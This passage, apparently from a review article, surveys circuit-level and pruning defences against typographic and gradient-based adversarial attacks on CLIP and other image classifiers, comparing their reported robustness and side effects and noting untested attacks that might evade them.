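| Words along the border | 57.1%, 49.9% | 34.4%, 45.0% | 39.5%, 3.1% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the strength $\alpha$ so that attack success would fall by 90 per cent, so the loss of accuracy on images without text is more informative than the fall itself. That loss was little more than one percentage point for two kinds of text and seven points for the third. Steering the same number of connections outside the circuit didn't give the same protection. However, the attack success rates before steering were oddly similar for the three kinds of text. In the paper's separate measurements, the word "ambulance" succeeded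 71 per cent of the time along the border and 40 per cent as one large word. All three defences may therefore have been tested on the large-word images.

### Attention heads that read

*Dyslexify* uses a simpler edit and measures its side effects more fully. It ranks attention heads by how much of their attention falls on the part of an image that contains text. It then switches heads off one by one, skipping any that don't help against text attacks, and stops before accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by a full percentage point. In five versions of CLIP, this switched off 4.5 to 10.1 per cent of the heads and raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words by 17 to 22 points.

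The edited models also became much worse at reading. On a word-recognition test, accuracy fell by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model and the test version. The smallest model fell from 56 to 25 per cent on the easier version. This loss may be acceptable in a model that diagnoses skin lesions, one of the uses *Dyslexify* tested, but not in one that has to read signs or labels.

The same researchers also tested a defence that requires no knowledge of circuits, in which they used text-detection software to find the words in an image and then blurred them. In all five models, accuracy under attack was 2 to 11 points higher with blurring than with *Dyslexify*. Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. However, it has to run on every image, whereas switching heads off adds no computation.

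In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the reading heads without labelled images. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, for each attention head and looked at which photographs activated its features. A feature for cats activates on photographs that look alike, while a feature for text activates on book covers, watermarks and product labels, which have little in common besides text. Heads whose features activate on such mixed sets are probably the reading heads.

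The table compares defences, with results averaged over five CLIP models. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 text attacks, and the last column covers photographs to which an image generator added words. Defense-Prefix leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged and learns a token to put before each category name.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
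| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, only when needed | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

The last version suppresses a head only if its output is unusually large compared with its output on photographs without text. In the largest model, this cut the loss on ordinary photographs from 3.3 points to 0.4.

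Liu and colleagues also ran the control that the traffic-light experiment lacked. For each model, they suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the selected set. Suppressing the random sets changed accuracy under text attack by an average of −5 to +8 points, while suppressing the selected heads raised it by 13 to 23. The selected heads gave a larger gain than the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. Suppressing random sets also reduced ordinary accuracy far more, by 4 to 12 points on average and by 62 in the worst case.

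The method worked less well in larger models that answer questions about images. Liu and colleagues tested three families of these models. Two improved modestly and the third didn't. In one family, randomly chosen heads did about as well as the selected ones, except on the hardest attacks.

These studies place the circuit at different depths. *Dyslexify* found the reading heads in the second half of CLIP, but Żukowska and colleagues could weaken attacks by steering connections into earlier layers. Both results make sense if the early layers hold information about the writing at the image patches where it appears, and later heads copy that information to the class token, the extra position CLIP takes its answer from. *Dyslexify* measured only what had reached the class token, so it would have missed the information in the earlier layers.

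### Why words are easier to defend against than pixel changes

A text attack exploits reading, an interpretable skill that CLIP learned. CLIP recognizes the word correctly but gives it too much weight. The same heads respond to "orange" and "espresso", so one edit can protect against many words. The text is also visible, so researchers can find the components involved by comparing matching images with and without it.

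An attack that changes pixels invisibly doesn't have to involve any such skill. The attacker follows the gradient and exploits whatever small sensitivities raise a wrong class's score. In Rathi and Yu's patching experiment on GoogLeNet, the neuron that best reversed an attack usually differed from one photograph to the next, so a defender could hardly switch off all such neurons.

Liu and colleagues found that their reading heads respond to the form of writing more than to its meaning. Replacing real words with scrambled letters hardly changed the ranking of the heads in a small CLIP model. The edit should therefore work for new words and similar fonts, but there is no reason to expect it to stop PGD attacks, and none of the four studies appears to have tested whether it does.

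### Rescaling fragile neurons

*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) describes an attempt to directly repair the first layer of a trained image classifier. The researchers removed each first-layer neuron in turn and measured the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. They called a neuron fragile if removing it left accuracy below the average across all removals, and null otherwise. This test identifies neurons that are important for classifying ordinary images, but it doesn't measure whether attacks change their activations more than those of other neurons.

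In one ResNet-50, only 37 per cent of the first-layer neurons were fragile, but an FGSM attack changed their outputs more on average than the null neurons' outputs on about 89 per cent of the images. The researchers then edited the weights of both groups. They treated the null neurons' weights as a noisy matrix, broke it down into patterns and capped the strongest ones. They multiplied the fragile neurons' weights by a factor slightly above 1, which depended on how much the capping had changed the null neurons' weights.

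After the edit, the attack concentrated on the fragile neurons in fewer images. The paper concludes that the model became more robust, but it gives no accuracy under attack for the edited model, and an attack that spreads over more neurons can do just as much harm. The scaling doesn't help, because it amplifies the attack's effect as much as the neuron's response. The researchers also used only FGSM, which is weaker than PGD.

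### Are pruned networks harder to attack?

Pruning could make a network more robust by removing small weights whose effects add up under attack, but it could also remove weights that help the network resist. The results depend heavily on how researchers choose which weights to remove and whether they train the network against attacks.

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, reviewed more than 50 papers and found 26 methods for making networks both small and robust. Fifteen prune after training, six before it and five during it. These methods usually aim to limit the loss of robustness rather than increase it. All but one use adversarial training at some stage, so pruning may contribute little to a pruned network's resistance to attacks.

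Some pruned networks are more robust than the dense networks they came from. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which networks that had lost up to about 96 per cent of their weights were more accurate under attack than the originals. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removed 80 per cent of the weights from classifiers to make them work on unfamiliar styles of image. The pruned models also beat ordinary dense ones at nearly every attack strength on two datasets. The paper suggests that the removed weights had given attackers more directions to exploit. However, ordinary dense networks are a weak baseline for robustness to attack.

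The most surprising results come from networks that nobody has trained. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) searched for subnetworks that classify images well with their random weights unchanged. The idea is that a very wide network contains so many subnetworks that a few should work by chance. If each has a probability $q$ of being good enough, and we treat $S$ of them as independent, the probability that none is good enough is

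$$(1-q)^S$$

With $q$ at one in a million and ten million subnetworks, this is about 0.00005.

*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) found subnetworks of this kind that were at least as accurate under attack as adversarially trained networks of similar size. The paper calls their robustness "inborn", but in Piras and colleagues' classification, the search for them uses adversarial training to decide which weights to keep. Choosing among millions of connections is a form of learning, even if their values never change.

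Selecting which connections to keep can be enough to make a network robust, provided the selection takes attacks into account. Hamblin and colleagues' pruning keeps the kernels that best preserve a neuron's response to photographs, without considering attacks. One could instead look for kernels that also limit how far an attack can shift that response. No published study appears to have done this for an early-vision neuron.

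### Which gains have survived stronger attacks?

Pruning papers used different attacks and settings, which makes their claims hard to compare, so Piras and colleagues retested existing methods with AutoAttack and a tuned version of a second attack. *S2AP* (2025) adds a step to existing robust pruning methods that makes the choice of which weights to remove less sensitive to small changes in the weights' scores. It improved accuracy under attack across several networks, including a vision transformer. Such gains are the most credible because they build on adversarial training, which has held up under years of stronger attacks.

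*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* also proposes switching at random between subnetworks, because an attack designed on one often fails on another. As with any random defence, an attacker who knows about the switching can average the gradients over many subnetworks, so a fair test would have to use that kind of attack.

For the text defences, the random-head controls show that the choice of circuit matters, but nobody appears to have tested the defences against an attacker who knows which circuit is missing. Such a test seems feasible, although *Dyslexify* argues that it isn't because one can't compute a gradient through the choice of words. An attacker could try thousands of words, fonts, sizes and positions on the edited model and keep whichever worked best. Liu and colleagues list handwriting, extreme warping and very faint text as plausible ways round their defence. The version that acts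 only when needed might also be evaded by text that misleads the model while keeping each head's output just below the threshold.

### Why a local repair can fail

Removing one path may not correct the model, because the signal may also travel through another. Suppose the correct category leads by 3 points until a written word adds 5 points to the wrong category through one path and 4 through another. Removing either path alone leaves the model wrong, by 1 or 2 points, but removing both corrects it. A search that tests one component at a time could reject both, and *Dyslexify* does skip any head that brings no improvement when tested.

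Real circuits seem to have such alternatives. When Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same category from different samples of images, any two circuits shared between 60 and 80 per cent of their combined connections. They take this as a sign that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. *Dyslexify* leaves a route open by design, because it stops heads from writing to the class token but not to the image patches, which many systems built on CLIP also use.

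Pixel attacks are especially hard to stop by repairing circuits because the attacker can recompute the gradient after every repair. Suppose an attacker has ten directions that each raise the wrong score by 1 point, and needs only 6 points. If a repair blocks three of them, the attack can still succeed because the other seven add up to 7 points. Suri and Evans's retrained model looked strong against PGD until they aimed attacks at several of its neurons separately.

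The removed parts are usually useful too. The clearest example is reading, which makes CLIP vulnerable but is also a skill people want it to have. The problem would probably be bigger in early vision, since most categories seem to share the same edge and colour detectors, as in Andrade and colleagues' AlexNet circuits. Switching off an exploitable edge detector would therefore affect almost everything the network recognises, so a repair there has to change how the detector responds while still letting it detect edges.
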